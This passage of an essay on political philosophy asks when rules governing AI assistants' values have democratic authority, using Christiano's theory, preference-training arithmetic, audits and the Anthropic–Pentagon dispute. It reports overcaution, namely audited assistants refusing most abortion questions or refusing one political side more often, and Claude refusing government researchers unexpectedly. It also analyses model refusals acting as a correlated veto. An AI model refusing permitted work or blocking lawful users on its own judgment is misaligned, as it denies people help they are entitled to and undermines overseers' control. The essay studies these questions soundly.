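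This rule has no authority because the legislature has singled out one religion, and anyone who compares the two responses can see that it has. An engineer has no duty to train a model to refuse the sect, and a member of the sect may work around the refusal if she can. Both should still obey the rest of the act.

The rule would treat the sect's members as inferiors even if nobody has a right to an AI system's help. Similarly, a town need not have a public library, but if it opened one to everyone except the sect's members, it would treat them as inferiors.

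Steingrüber and Baum's account of coercion gives the supporter a better argument. The woman can type out the prayers herself, so perhaps the rule does not coerce her. But Christiano's limit applies to any clear inequality, even without coercion or much harm, as with the citizen barred from one or two elections.

A legislature that wanted the same result could write the rule without mentioning the sect. Suppose the sect slaughters a lamb at its spring festival, and the act forbids AI assistants to help anyone kill an animal. Supporters say the rule protects animals, and many of them mean it. If assistants must also refuse to help hunters and farmers, the rule is probably an ordinary one that the sect should obey while it campaigns for repeal. If the act exempts hunting and farming, so that in practice it restricts only the festival, the sect's members can see that the rule is meant to target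 them.

### Refusing everyone help with political organising

Another rule forbids assistants to help anyone organise politically. They may not draft a petition, plan a march or keep a list of volunteers, whichever party the user supports. The rule formally treats everyone alike, as a ban on all public meetings would.

If people can easily organise in other ways, the rule is only a nuisance and keeps its authority. Political parties organised long before AI assistants existed. Supporters may also have a respectable reason for the rule, because assistants can write thousands of messages that each exploit a different voter's fears.

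Christiano takes that danger seriously. He describes wrongful manipulation as influencing someone through a flaw in her reasoning that the manipulator knows about but she doesn't notice or can't correct. Their purposes must also conflict, so that without the flaw she would have chosen something the manipulator didn't want. Political equality suffers when some groups regularly manipulate others.

Christiano does not think that targeting is manipulative in itself. An algorithm could also show people arguments they had not encountered. A rule against deceptive messages would address the danger of manipulation without stopping a tenants' group from asking an AI assistant to schedule a meeting.

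The case against the full ban gets stronger as people come to depend on assistants. Christiano points out that most citizens have little time, money or energy to spend on politics. The cleaner who works nights might be able to run a campaign for better bus services if an assistant wrote the letters and kept the accounts. The ban would prevent her from running it, while a party with paid staff would only have a few more hours' work to do.

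If assistants became the usual way to organise, as the telephone and email once were, the rule would take away a large part of freedom of association and would have no authority over anyone. Before that point, its authority seems to weaken unevenly. The party still has to obey the rule because it has lost almost nothing, but the cleaner's duty is weaker because the rule takes away the means that could have given her an effective say.

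This resembles the failure to provide an economic minimum, except that here one rule causes the problem. Repealing that rule would solve it, so the cleaner has as much reason as before to obey the speed limit.

### Staying neutral on abortion

The act also requires assistants to stay neutral on abortion. If someone asks whether abortion is wrong, an assistant must set out the main arguments on each side without recommending either. Some opponents of abortion think this treats killing as a matter of opinion, and some supporters of abortion rights think it treats their freedom the same way.

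The rule keeps its authority. Informed people disagree about both abortion and how a widely used assistant should discuss it, so an equal vote is a fair way to decide. Nobody loses a core right, since both sides can still publish, preach, vote and argue with their neighbours. The rule may be a bad one, since an assistant that argued for the correct view might do more good, but the taxpayer has to set aside the same kind of objection.

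Huang and colleagues' experiment shows what neutrality can look like in practice. The model trained on the public's principles declined to give opinions on political questions more often than the model trained on Anthropic's principles. As a result, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every American political group in the test, from very conservative to very liberal. But it did answer a question of evidence that the other model refused. When asked if the moon landing was fake, it explained at length why scientists think the landing was real.

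That distinction between opinion and evidence also matters for abortion. Suppose a woman asks where the nearest lawful clinic is, and the assistant replies with arguments for and against abortion. The reply is neutral in tone, but it withholds a fact she needs to exercise a right. If the act required such replies, its supporters could not defend the requirement as neutral, and it would be much closer to the refusal to help the sect.

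A legislature might require every assistant to argue for the majority's view. Governments already campaign against smoking, so taking a side does not by itself violate public equality. But if all assistants gave one side's arguments and suppressed the other's, the minority would find it much harder to make its case. The majority would also be using the law to protect its opinion from correction. Such a rule would probably exceed the legislature's authority, and the violation would be clearer if people had trouble finding the missing arguments elsewhere.

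### Following the majority in training

The act's last rule tells developers to train assistants on the preferences of a representative sample of citizens, rather than listing what assistants must refuse. The assistants are to give the answers that most people prefer. Every citizen's preference counts equally, but the same group disagrees with the majority on question after question, like the fishing families on the island who lost every vote by sixty to forty.

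Training can turn a modest majority among people into near unanimity in an assistant's answers. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a program scores each answer so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. If sixty islanders prefer the farmers' answer to a question about the shore and forty prefer the fishing families', the odds in favour of the farmers' answer are 1.5 to 1. The developer then trains the assistant to give high-scoring answers, while limiting how far it moves from its earlier behaviour.

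Suppose the assistant initially gives each answer half the time. The standard version of this method multiplies the odds of the farmers' answer by 1.5 raised to some power, which is higher when the restraint is weaker. If the power is 1, the assistant ends up giving the farmers' answer 60 per cent of the time. If it is 10, the odds become about 58 to 1, so the assistant gives the farmers' answer 98 per cent of the time, even though the fishing families supplied 40 per cent of the preferences.

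With a power of 1, the assistant would behave as if it drew one islander's ballot at random for each answer. The fishing families would do better, but the assistant would give different answers to the same question on different days, which would make it of little use to anybody.

The arithmetic is harmless if the majority keeps changing, because a person in the minority on one question will be in the majority on most others. Fixed blocs make it harmful, and here training may be worse than a legislature. In a legislature, the fishing families' representatives might offer to support a new road in return for control of the shore. People who compare answers separately cannot make such a bargain, and the program that calculates the scores cannot record that the families care far more about the shore than about the road.

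The training rule's authority over the group depends on how the group does in elections and in the legislature. If it wins its share of votes there, it can find allies and get the rule changed, and it should obey in the meantime. If it loses there as well, it has no effective say in either place, and the rule has no authority over it. Other citizens still have to obey, for the same reason the farmers have to obey the island's laws.

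Between these two cases, a group might win its share of votes on roads and taxes but always lose on the questions people ask assistants, such as how to raise children or what happened in the country's last war. One answer that a parent dislikes matters little, but if children ask such questions every day and always get the majority's answers, their parents' interest in being at home in the world suffers badly. The rule's authority over these families seems to weaken as the assistant replaces other teachers.

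There is some evidence that such a tilt is hard to remove. Huang and colleagues compared the answers of the model trained on the public's principles, and of the one trained on Anthropic's, with those of political groups in American opinion surveys. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than of conservatives, and using the public's principles instead of Anthropic's made no measurable difference to the tilt. Both models had learned from the same text and the same human feedback about helpfulness, so the tilt may have come from there. These were small models from 2023, and later ones may behave differently. But the result suggests that a fair vote on the written principles may not give a minority much influence over how an assistant answers.

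### Requiring agreement across groups

Huang and colleagues tried to protect minorities when they chose the principles. They selected statements by group-aware consensus rather than simply by number of votes. This measure sorts voters into groups by how they voted, then multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement. If 90 per cent of one group and 85 per cent of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77. The cut-off in the experiment was about 0.72, so this statement would pass. A statement supported by 95 per cent of one group but only 40 per cent of the other would score 0.38 and fail.

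On the island, a principle that every farmer supported and every fishing family opposed would have a majority of sixty to forty but a score of zero. Since the farmers cannot get a principle adopted without the families, the method gives the families something like the strong right of consultation that Christiano recommends.

However, the method protects only the groups it finds, and it found two among the 1,002 Americans. Suppose one of them had 500 members, including 20 from a small religion. If all 20 opposed a statement and the other 480 supported it, the group's support would be 96 per cent. With 95 per cent support in the other group, the statement would score 0.91, far above the cut-off. A statement that insulted the religion could therefore pass as consensus.

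The method also cannot settle questions on which the groups disagree. Steingrüber and Baum worry that what everyone can accept will be a lowest common denominator, too thin to govern an AI system. Someone then has to fill the gaps, which again subjects people to values they did not choose. On abortion, for example, the method would probably reject every statement that took a side, but the assistant would still have to respond when asked about it.

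Separate settings would sometimes be a better remedy. OpenAI says that no single set of behaviours is likely to suit everyone, and suggests that future work might define several defaults for people with different values. This would work like partial autonomy: the fishing families could have an assistant that taught in their own language and described the shore as they saw it, with little burden on the farmers. Separate settings would not help where one person's setting affects somebody else, as when a landlord's assistant chooses which applicants can see a flat.

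### Whether people can see what a model has learned

All these judgments assume that people can find out with reasonable effort how an assistant treats them, as weak publicity requires. A citizen cannot read an assistant's values the way she can read a tax law, because training stores them in billions of numbers that she cannot interpret and that engineers can interpret only a little.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a model's values much more easily when they are set out in a written constitution than when they come from the unexplained choices of hired raters. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise presents the Spec as a public reference point that people can criticise.

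But a published list shows only what the developer intended. It is like the debtor telling the creditor by telephone that he has paid, when the creditor cannot find the payment. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models followed the Model Spec significantly better than its best system had the previous May, but with "significant room for growth". Abiri argues that a public constitution lets people see the general principles behind a system, but that the reasons for a particular answer often remain hidden.

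According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if necessary, and that opaque computer systems could make this impossible. Christiano accepts that nobody, including the programmers, fully understands how complex algorithms work, but he doubts that this differs in kind from the public's ignorance of how professionals design election campaigns.

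Weak publicity gives some support to Christiano's more relaxed view, because it concerns whether a principle is being followed, not how a decision was made. Anyone can check a registrar's work by comparing the electoral roll with a list of residents, without knowing the registrar's reasoning. People could test an assistant in a similar way by sending it 1,000 requests for help with the sect's prayers and 1,000 otherwise identical requests about Methodist prayers. If it refused 300 of the first and 20 of the second, they would not need to understand the model to see that it treated the sect worse.

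Smaller differences are harder to see. If the assistant refused 25 of the sect's requests and 20 of the Methodists', the gap could easily be due to chance. A difference might also show up only in how warm or detailed the answers were, which people would judge differently. Learned values can therefore meet weak publicity when an assistant excludes a group outright, but may not when it serves a group slightly worse on thousands of occasions.

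A single user would also struggle to notice even a large difference in treatment. The woman turned away at a polling station can watch her neighbours go in, but a member of the sect who gets a refusal sees only her own screen and may suppose that the assistant refuses everyone. She can learn the truth with reasonable effort only if she can compare her results with other people's or if somebody has published a test. A developer that forbade such tests, or changed its model so often that the results were always out of date, would deny people the means of seeing how it treated them.

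The rule about majority preferences also gives people no written principle to compare with the assistant's behaviour. They could still test whether the assistant excluded the sect by comparing two groups of users. But they could not easily test whether it gave the answers most citizens preferred, because few people know what most citizens prefer on thousands of questions. The citizens who voted for the rule would have to take the developer's word that their preferences had made any difference.

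## Who could judge a violation in AI values

If a legislature forbade AI assistants to help the sect with its prayers, the rule would have no authority under Christiano's theory, but someone would still have to recognize the violation and act on it. Anyone who takes on that job should meet Christiano's test for courts, which is to reliably catch clear violations of public equality and leave the legislature's other choices alone.

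### The developer's judgment

The developer would face the question first, because its engineers have to train the rule into the model or leave it out. It also knows more about the model than anyone else. It can test a model before release, look for patterns across millions of conversations and correct a fault for every user at once.

Some developers have already committed to limits like Christiano's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance, targeted exclusion or eroding participation in civic processes. Refusing to help members of one religion with their prayers would clearly be targeted exclusion.

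A developer is less certain to leave other choices alone. After its 2025 survey, OpenAI declined to adopt two preferences that many participants shared. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, gives the company's reasons. Many participants wanted ChatGPT to write more tailored political content, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individualised political targeting. Many also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it had already meant to allow this, but that doing so responsibly required more research and product work.

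OpenAI added that participants had judged each behaviour in isolation. They had rated erotica, for example, without considering children's safety or the danger of users becoming emotionally reliant on a chatbot.

These are respectable reasons, but neither preference clearly violates public equality. Letting adults read erotica does not make anyone else an inferior. Tailored political messages can undermine political equality if they exploit people's weaknesses, but a leaflet about bus fares written for bus passengers is also tailored, and informed people disagree about where to draw the line. OpenAI weighed risk and feasibility rather than asking whether anyone would lose their equal standing, so a court that struck down two laws for the same reasons would fail Christiano's test. Unlike such a court, OpenAI did not override anyone's authority, because the survey had none.

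The later history of the erotica decision shows who else can influence a developer. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would provide erotica to verified adults. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he responded to objections by saying the company was "not the elected moral police of the world". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, accused AI companies of choosing profits over children's lives. Her office's press release, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), points out that less than a day before the announcement, the governor had vetoed a bill to protect minors who use companion chatbots. In March 2026 OpenAI shelved the plan after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves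 erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

Altman was right that nobody had elected OpenAI, but the company still had to decide, and it changed course twice without asking the public again. Its investors could press their objections in a way the survey's participants could not.

OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* comes closer to a core right. It forbids users to generate campaign emails, texts and posts at scale, or to write messages for particular segments of voters, even if a person checks each message before it goes out. The rules apply to everyone, not only official campaigns, so a tenants' group that wanted to email a whole town about a referendum would probably have to write the emails without ChatGPT. If people came to depend on assistants for organising, someone would have to judge when this burden had become a violation, and OpenAI would be judging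 its own rules.

A developer may also misread what the public agrees on. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that nearly everyone wants an assistant to be truthful, but that people disagree about how to know what is true. It concludes that decisions about a model's values are political and that companies should stop making them purely in private.

### A contract demand is not a vote

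Unlike Altman, an elected government can say that the voters chose it. In 2026 the American government relied on this argument in a dispute with Anthropic over who may decide how the military uses Claude.

The military had used Claude since 2024. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The two sides were therefore arguing less about any planned operation than about whether a supplier could prohibit certain uses.

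In late February and early March, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military work. Hegseth's department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that the government had never before applied this label to a domestic company.

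According to CGTN (2026), the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that control of military operations belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". There is a serious argument behind this view. Congress decides which uses of force and surveillance are lawful, and voters can remove a president who abuses his powers. A company that adds its own prohibitions seems to put its judgment above everyone else's, as the taxpayer did when she kept her money.

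Anthropic's lawyer told an appeals court in May that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This is a good answer to the comparison with the taxpayer, who withheld money she legally owed. Anthropic declined to sell something on terms it disliked, and a law that permits a use of AI does not require anyone to supply the AI.

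Citizens had an equal say in electing the president, but neither they nor their representatives had voted for the department's demand that AI developers accept "all lawful purposes". A contract term proposed by an official does not gain the authority of a statute just because voters elected the official's superior. Christiano's theory therefore gives the government much less support here than Blanche's remark suggests. It gives Anthropic no right to rule either, because nobody voted for the company's restrictions.

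If Congress had passed a law requiring developers to supply the military for every lawful purpose, however, Anthropic would normally have a duty to obey it, unless the law clearly violated public equality. Monitoring one religion's members would clearly violate it, but monitoring everybody would be more like the law that lets the police open anyone's letters, which people can reasonably disagree about. Autonomous weapons would mostly endanger foreigners, so Anthropic would have to appeal to an external limit and argue that the danger outweighed its duty to obey.

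An elected government is well placed to correct a developer that mistreats the sect, since the sect's members can vote for the government but are not represented on the developer's board. The government is a poor judge of its own violations, since a legislature that forbade assistants to help the sect would have done so deliberately. It can also punish a developer that refuses to cooperate, which makes other developers less likely to refuse even when refusing is right.

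### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of reasons "slim". According to MeriTalk, she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, but she left the department free to choose another supplier lawfully. In March she had written that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command.

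On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms of use. The government feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. The dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent.

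The two rulings can stand together because the statutes define a supply-chain risk differently. The rulings also differ on what the government was reacting to. Lin found that it had punished Anthropic for speaking out, while the appeals court found that the government's order resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as open in November.

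Both courts considered whether the government had stayed within its powers, not whether Claude ought to refuse to help with surveillance or autonomous weapons. Christiano's test requires this restraint, because judges who do not choose a model's values cannot strike down other people's reasonable choices about them. A court could still catch a clear violation. If an act forbade assistants to help the sect, a judge could read the act and compare its treatment of the sect with its treatment of the Methodists, without knowing how the model worked.

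Courts may do worse when the government appeals to national security. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with the military during an active conflict. Such deference may be sensible when a company stands to lose contracts, but if judges deferred in the same way when the government used AI to monitor the sect, they might miss the violations that a court is supposed to catch.

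A court also has less law and evidence to rely on when a model mistreats people without a written rule. The American constitution restrains governments, so the sect could not use it against a company that acted on its own. The sect would have to rely on ordinary laws against discrimination, and lawyers still disagree about how far some of them apply to online services. It would need statistical evidence as well, because a company can always say one refusal was an accident. Litigation is also slow: Judge Lin ruled about six months after the designations and the appeals court took nearly a month longer. In that time a developer may replace its model more than once, so by the time a judge found that a model had treated the sect unfairly, most people might have stopped using it.

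### Auditors and the law

Outside auditors can supply the evidence that courts lack, because they can send a model thousands of requests and change one detail at a time. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested how six systems answered questions about abortion from users with different politics. OpenAI's GPT refused 7 per cent of the time, while the other five refused 76 to 100 per cent. GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral refused conservatives significantly more often than liberals. Claude refused liberals more often, and Grok refused both equally.

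The large difference between GPT and the others does not show that any developer violated public equality, since people reasonably disagree about whether an assistant should take a position on abortion. The differences between users are more troubling, even where they are smaller. If two people ask the same question and only one gets an answer because of her politics, she has reason to think that the assistant treats her as less than an equal. Whether the violation is clear depends on the size and consistency of the difference, since a statistically significant difference can still be too small for anyone to care about.

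Auditors can also raise false alarms. Suppose an auditor compares an assistant's treatment of each of 200 groups with its treatment of everyone else, using a test with a 5 per cent false positive rate. Even if the assistant treats every group alike, she will report about 10 violations. If she retests those 10 with new requests, an average of about 0.5 false reports will remain. Courts cannot easily repeat their trials. An auditor's mistakes also do less harm than a court's, because she can only publish a finding, which the developer or the legislature can answer, as a legislature answers a court under weak judicial review.

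An auditor needs a standard to test against. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a way to measure whether models follow their developers' published rules. An auditor could use it to catch a developer that promised to treat religions equally and did not. But if an act required assistants to refuse the sect, an obedient model would pass. The auditor would have to test for equal treatment as well as obedience, and someone would have to decide which differences in treatment matter.

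Current laws give auditors and courts more power over safety than over values. California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks, such as the risk of an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Refusing to print a grandmother's prayers in large type is far below that threshold. The law also does not require an independent audit.

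The European Union's AI Act goes further, letting the European Commission evaluate the most capable models, with help from independent experts, for serious risks to fundamental rights as well as safety. A model that refused to help followers of a large religion across Europe might well pose such a risk. A small sect would have a weaker case, because the Act covers harms that spread on a large scale, whereas Christiano's limit protects even a single citizen. Many developers have also signed the voluntary code that accompanies the Act. It names four risks they must always assess: weapons capable of mass casualties, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation comes closest to a question about values.

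Auditors who test the public version of an assistant may also learn little about the versions that governments use. In the Anthropic dispute, according to Lawfare, the government worried that the company had built undisclosed restrictions into its products. An auditor with access to the military version could have looked for them. She could also have checked whether the department was using the model to monitor Americans, but only if the department had let her see what it was doing.

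### What users can notice

Users are best placed to know how an assistant has treated them. A member of the sect can tell without an expert that it refused to help with her prayers, and thousands of complaints about the same refusal would be hard to ignore. Users can also make a developer reverse a decision. In 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many people had grown attached to. The backlash, which Nolan (2025) describes in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, led the company to bring it back for paying customers.

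But that protest was about a product people missed, and nobody had lost equal standing. How much pressure users put on a developer depends on their numbers, how much they pay and how loudly they complain. A small sect may lack all three, while a large group can complain as loudly about a fair rule it dislikes as about an unfair one.

The audit of political answers suggests another reason users would miss some violations. All the systems except Google's Gemma tended to lean towards the user's own politics when they answered. A conservative and a liberal could therefore each find the assistant reasonable without realising that it gave them different answers, since people who disagree about politics may seldom compare them. Users are most useful as witnesses, whose complaints can help an auditor decide where to look.

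### A model that refuses

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the values it tries to train into the model. The constitution directs Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic reasons that people who tried to seize power in the past needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, any of whom could refuse. If AI systems took over their work, this check might disappear, and Anthropic wants Claude's refusals to help replace it.

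To assess whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is acquiring the power through a process widely recognised as fair, whether courts, elections and other checks still apply to it, and whether it is being used openly. Claude could identify a coup or a rigged election with these tests. A law that took away the sect's votes might fail the second, because it weakens elections as a check on the majority. But the ban on the sect's worship could pass all three, since the legislature adopted it openly by a fair vote and a later legislature could repeal it. Claude is also supposed to give weight to equal and fair treatment, so it might refuse to help enforce the ban on that ground. But the constitution's provisions on illegitimate power were mainly written for people who get round fair procedures, whereas Christiano's limits also apply to majorities that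 follow them.

A refusal by Claude would resemble civil disobedience in that other people can see it and argue about it. Claude's constitution lets it decline a task and say so, as a conscientious objector would, but not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist retraining.

However, the refusal could resemble a court's veto in its reach. Suppose a country has 1,000 registrars, and each has a 90 per cent chance of recognising that the law against the sect has no authority and refusing to apply it. About 900 will refuse. If all 1,000 offices instead use copies of one model with the same chance of doing so, nearly every office will probably refuse, but there is a 10 per cent chance that hardly any will. Similarly, if each registrar has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a sound law, about 50 offices will fail to apply it. With the model, there is a 5 per cent chance that the law will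 stop working almost everywhere. Anthropic's constitution notes that copies of a model tend to make the same choices and that their mistakes therefore compound.

In practice, copies of a model would not agree perfectly, because people word their requests differently. But a mistaken model would still be harder to correct than a mistaken registrar, and in some ways harder than a mistaken court. A court hears both sides, publishes its reasons and may have its rulings reviewed by a higher court, while a model may have only one official's description of the case.

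Unlike a court that strikes down a law, a model that refuses to help leaves the law in force, and a registrar can still remove names from the roll by hand. Its refusal is therefore close to ordinary disobedience when people can easily do the work without it, and becomes more like a veto as they lose the staff or skill to do so. The appeals court was persuaded by the fear of a refusal close to a veto, since a soldier in the middle of an operation may have no time to find another way. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals that the court cited. This suggests the refusals were correctable, but they also show that a model can refuse when its developer did not intend it to.

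A restriction that the developer states in advance is safer in this respect than one that the model first applies during an emergency, because the government can contest it, buy another product or train its staff to work without one. There is also a good case for limiting the model's own judgment to violations that are clear from the request itself, such as an instruction to remove everyone of one religion from an electoral roll. If the violation depends on facts the model cannot check, it would do better to refer the decision to a person.

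Even then, the model would not be a judge independent of its developer. Anthropic wrote the constitution and trained Claude on it, so when Claude refuses in a case that Anthropic foresaw, it is largely applying Anthropic's judgment. In cases that nobody foresaw, the training may lead to results that Anthropic would not have chosen. Either way, the developer can retrain the model, and under the constitution Claude should not resist. This is a sensible protection against a model that refuses sound laws, but it also means that a developer, or a government that had gained control of one, could train a model to help exclude the sect. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general models, and the company says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. A model's refusal is therefore a better check on an official who merely uses the model than on anyone who controls its training.
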